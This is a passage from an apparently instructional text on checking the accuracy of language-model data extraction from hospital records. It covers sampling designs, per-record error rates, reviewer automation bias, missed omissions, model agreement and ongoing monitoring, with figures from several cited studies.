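In the earlier example of a medication list, checking the anticoagulant entry was worthwhile unless the error rate was below 0.04%. Showing that the rate is that low would take 7,500 records without a single error, all from patients who take an anticoagulant. At ten minutes a chart, that is 1,250 hours of reading. If 5% of the hospital's patients take such a drug, a random sample would need 150,000 charts to include that many of them. So in practice, a hospital can't show by sampling that this entry is safe to use unchecked, however good the model is.

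A stratified sample can make better use of experts' time than a simple random sample. The team divides the records into groups and samples randomly within each, checking a larger share of groups that are rare or where errors do the most harm. Suppose a model reads 10,000 charts, lists a drug allergy in 500 and reports none in 9,500. A simple random sample of 300 would include only about 15 charts with a listed allergy. If experts instead check 150 from each group, they might find 15 errors among the charts with a listed allergy and 3 among the others. Pooling the groups would give an error rate of 6%, which is too high because the sample overrepresents charts with a listed allergy. Weighting each group by its share of the 10,000 charts gives 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.4%.

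An estimated 50 errors are in charts with a listed allergy and about 190 are in charts without one. This suggests that most of the errors are missed allergies, but the evidence is weak. The 190 is based on only three errors in 150 charts, and the true number could be anywhere from about 40 to 540. A team that checked only the allergies the model had listed would have found none of the missed ones.

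Clinicians often check far fewer records. Those who worked with Sivaraman and colleagues found that labeling a proper sample took too long, and one described checking five patients at a time and then improving the instructions. This is a reasonable way to find bad instructions, but a batch without errors is weak evidence that the model is accurate. If the model makes a mistake on 10% of patients, a batch of five will contain no errors 59% of the time.

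### Why to count records, not fields

The team behind *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, a dataset that turns 300,720 hospital discharge summaries into tables, had three doctors check the model's output. Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, chose the sample size with the standard formula for estimating a percentage. They expected an accuracy of about 80% and wanted to know it to within 6 percentage points, which gave

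1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.06² ≈ 171 records

for each of the ten sections they checked, such as allergies or past medical history. The doctors made 13,744 judgments on single items. They marked 231 omissions, 157 wrong attributes (for example, a single dose of a drug recorded as a daily one), 42 altered meanings, 14 inventions and 10 passages that started or ended in the wrong place.

| Section | Items correct | Records with every item correct |
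| --- | --- | --- |
| Past medical history | 95.2% | 72.8% |
| Physical examination | 95.2% | 80.7% |
| Discharge medications | 97.2% | 84.8% |
| Medications on admission | 99.3% | 95.4% |

Schwethelm and colleagues treat per-item accuracy as the main measure for researchers who combine data from many patients. Per-record accuracy matters more to a doctor, as it did with the liver disease summaries.

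Treating the record as the unit also makes statistical sense because errors cluster, and one badly written note can produce ten of them. The doctors judged about 2,700 items of past medical history. If these had been independent, the margin of error would have been about 0.8 points. The team calculated it by resampling whole records and got 1.5 points, so the items carried about as much information as 800 independent ones. Treating all 2,700 as independent would therefore make the result look much more certain than it is.

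The sample supports conclusions only about the records it was drawn from. Simple rules, not a language model, handled 99.1% of the allergy sections, and the team didn't have the doctors review that output because anyone can inspect a rule. The 99.8% accuracy for allergies therefore seems to describe fewer than one section in a hundred. The doctors also marked 24% of the discharge-medication judgments as ambiguous, mostly because one of them used that label whenever a note left out a drug's strength, and the accuracy figure excludes those judgments. Excluding unclear cases is defensible, but a user would most want to know how the model behaves on them.

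The doctors didn't always agree. Two of them judged the same 50 records for each section. For past medical history, their verdicts matched on 90% of the items but on only 56% of whole records, even though the comparison counted "ambiguous" and "correct" as the same answer. So a score of 72.8% for whole records depends partly on which doctor did the checking.

### Another hospital, another result

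*Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* (Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 notes from a Pakistani cancer hospital network. Six clinicians labelled the notes, and their majority vote became the reference answer. Four small medical language models had learned the task from US notes. GPT-3.5 had no special training. The scores below are F1 scores for finding medical problems, tests and treatments.

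| Model | US notes | Pakistani notes | Pakistani notes, after training on local notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GatorTron | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| BioMegatron | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| BioBERT | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.91 | not trained |

The models' ranking on US notes reversed on the Lahore notes, so a hospital in Lahore that had chosen a model by its US scores would have rejected GPT-3.5, which did best on the hospital's own notes. Part of the change may come from the labels, since two teams of annotators can mark the start and end of a phrase differently. All five models are also much less capable than current ones. GPT-3.5's better result gives some reason to hope that large general-purpose models hold up better on notes from other countries, but the study tested only one such model, so this remains uncertain. A hospital could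 judge the models more reliably by testing them on a few hundred of its own records than by relying on any published score.

### What people miss when they review every record

The results of full review look good on average. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, the four clinicians were 68% accurate working unaided and 89% accurate when they checked and corrected the model's entries for ten patients each. The median time per patient fell from 9.4 minutes to 3.6. The gains were largest for facts scattered over many notes. *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)* found the same pattern for eye surgery, where reviewers were 97% accurate with the tool and 82% accurate without it. The tool alone scored 96% on basic items and 93% on the hardest ones. Reviewers added two or three points to that, which suggests that most of the accuracy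 came from the tool.

Like the two trials of hospital coders, neither study separates the cases the model got right from those it got wrong. A reviewer who accepted all of the model's output would also have looked good in the eye study. The experiments that do separate the two kinds of case tested diagnosis, not chart abstraction, and their results are less reassuring.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with simulated suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In real work, a tool that is wrong 30% of the time would probably lose its users' trust. In a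 simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI advice also lowered accuracy below the level people reached without advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 questions unaided. They then saw Llama 4 Scout's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When they disagreed with the model, their final answer depended heavily on whether they thought the sources supported the model's answer.

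| | Doctor thought a source supported the model's answer | Doctor thought no source did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model right, doctor wrong at first: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Model wrong, doctor right at first: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The 35% is alarming, but it comes from only 23 decisions, and the study doesn't show that the sources caused the mistakes. Every doctor saw sources, so there was no comparison group without them, and doctors who already found the model's answer convincing may have been quicker to accept its sources.

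Other evidence suggests that such effects vary considerably. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a randomized simulation with about 20 radiology residents, found that those with more advanced training were much less prone to automation bias, although the sample is too small to estimate the size of the difference. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial, tested a chatbot that prepared reports for specialists before they saw a patient. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the reports from those of doctors who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying in real clinics, but it doesn't show what doctors did with the reports that were wrong. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), meta-analyses from 2026 found that language models improve clinicians' diagnoses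 on average, but the effects differ widely between studies.

Reviewing extracted data should be easier than reading a mammogram, because the right answer is usually somewhere in the chart. But *Cognitive reshaping* also reports that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify. A reviewer with the right page open can verify "metformin 500 mg" in seconds, but has to read the whole chart to verify "no history of stroke".

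### Why omissions are harder to spot than inventions

Omissions are hard to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong, and the design of a review tool can make them harder to spot. In the bowel disease study, the screen showed only the values that the model had found, and the team acknowledges that reviewers couldn't see what the model had missed. The same design saved time, as reviewers finished in 3.6 minutes because they weren't reading the whole chart.

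Of the 454 errors that three doctors marked in *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, 231 were omissions. Someone who checked only the filled-in fields would have caught at most 223 errors, or 49%. If that person missed one visible error in ten, the share would fall to 44%. The doctors found the omissions because they compared the complete source text with the output, one section at a time, which is much slower than approving a list.

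A hospital can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some. It takes records with known answers, deletes a drug from some and changes a dose in others, mixes them into the reviewers' normal queue, and removes them before anything reaches a patient's chart. If reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted errors, their catch rate is 75%, plus or minus about 12 percentage points. The hospital should count omissions and wrong entries separately, because a high catch rate for wrong doses could hide a very low one for missing drugs. If reviewers miss many omissions, searching the chart for the names of a few dangerous drugs would probably help more than asking reviewers to be careful.

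### Source quotations and agreement between models

A link to the source passage makes visible errors easier to catch, as with Duke's chart tool. The clinicians who worked with Sivaraman and colleagues valued jumping from an extracted value to its place in the note. For a dose or a date, comparing the value with the quoted text is almost a complete check.

Checking an answer against a quotation works less well when the quotation is accurate but incomplete. If a 2023 letter gives a cancer as stage 2 and a 2025 scan report shows that it has spread, a model could return stage 2 with an accurate quotation, and a reviewer who reads only the quotation will approve it. The doctors tested by Chanda and colleagues may have made a similar mistake when a source seemed to support a wrong answer. Explanations have had mixed results too. *AI Consilium* cites a randomized study in which biased AI recommendations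 made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

Using several models reduces a different kind of error, the kind that one model makes and another doesn't. Poser and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Pro and o3-mini on each report and kept an answer when at least two matched. Suppose three models each get 5% of yes/no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong on 0.7% of questions. If half of each model's errors come from notes that mislead all three, the figure is 2.7%, and in nearly all of those cases all three models give the same wrong answer.

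In practice, errors do overlap. Poser and colleagues found that the models tended to go wrong on the same items as the human readers, such as past treatments. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on published orthopaedic studies instead of health records. At least one of the two models was fully correct on more than 90% of the simpler fields, but on only about 84% of the fields about patients and operations. Both fell short on the other 16% or so of these harder fields, usually by leaving out a detail. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* also warns that an AI system used to grade another may share its errors.

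Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. It marks records that a person should read, just as registries send doubtful reports to staff. Poser and colleagues excluded answers without a majority from the analysis instead of counting them as errors. Unless somebody fills in these gaps, the remaining data won't represent all the patients. The pathology reports that the registry software declined create the same problem.

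### Setting the threshold and checking it again

The people accountable for how the data is used should decide, before they see the model's scores, how many errors are too many. For a survival study, those people are the researchers who will publish the result. For a drug list, they are the clinicians and the hospital's safety staff. The developers can report the model's performance, but they have an interest in a threshold that it passes. If a billing office and a ward use the same field, the ward's threshold should apply. If a person will review every record, as with billing codes, the threshold should apply to the reviewed output.

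An expert check is no longer valid once the software, the records or the use of the data changes. In their review of extraction methods, Chen and colleagues recommend keeping the versions of the model, prompt and form fixed, and keeping a set of test records to rerun whenever one of them changes. A new version should then run on a limited scale before the full release, and the hospital should be able to go back to the old one. A new hospital, note template or use for the same data is also a reason to repeat the test, even if the software is identical.

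When a hospital replaces one model version with another, it can rerun the test without having experts read every record again. It runs both versions on, say, 3,000 records and has experts read only those where the answers differ, because on the rest both versions are right or both are wrong. If experts read 40 such records and find the new version right on 30 and the old one right on 10, the new version makes 20 fewer errors. As with the stroke reports, this shows which version is better but not how often that version is wrong, so the hospital still needs an occasional random sample.

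That sampling should continue even when nobody has deliberately changed anything, because doctors' habits and suppliers' software change without notice. If the hospital checks 100 random records a month, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 10% would probably be obvious in the first month, but a rise from 2% to 3% would take more than a year to detect. A hospital that can't accept the smaller rise needs to check many more records or keep a person reviewing the field.
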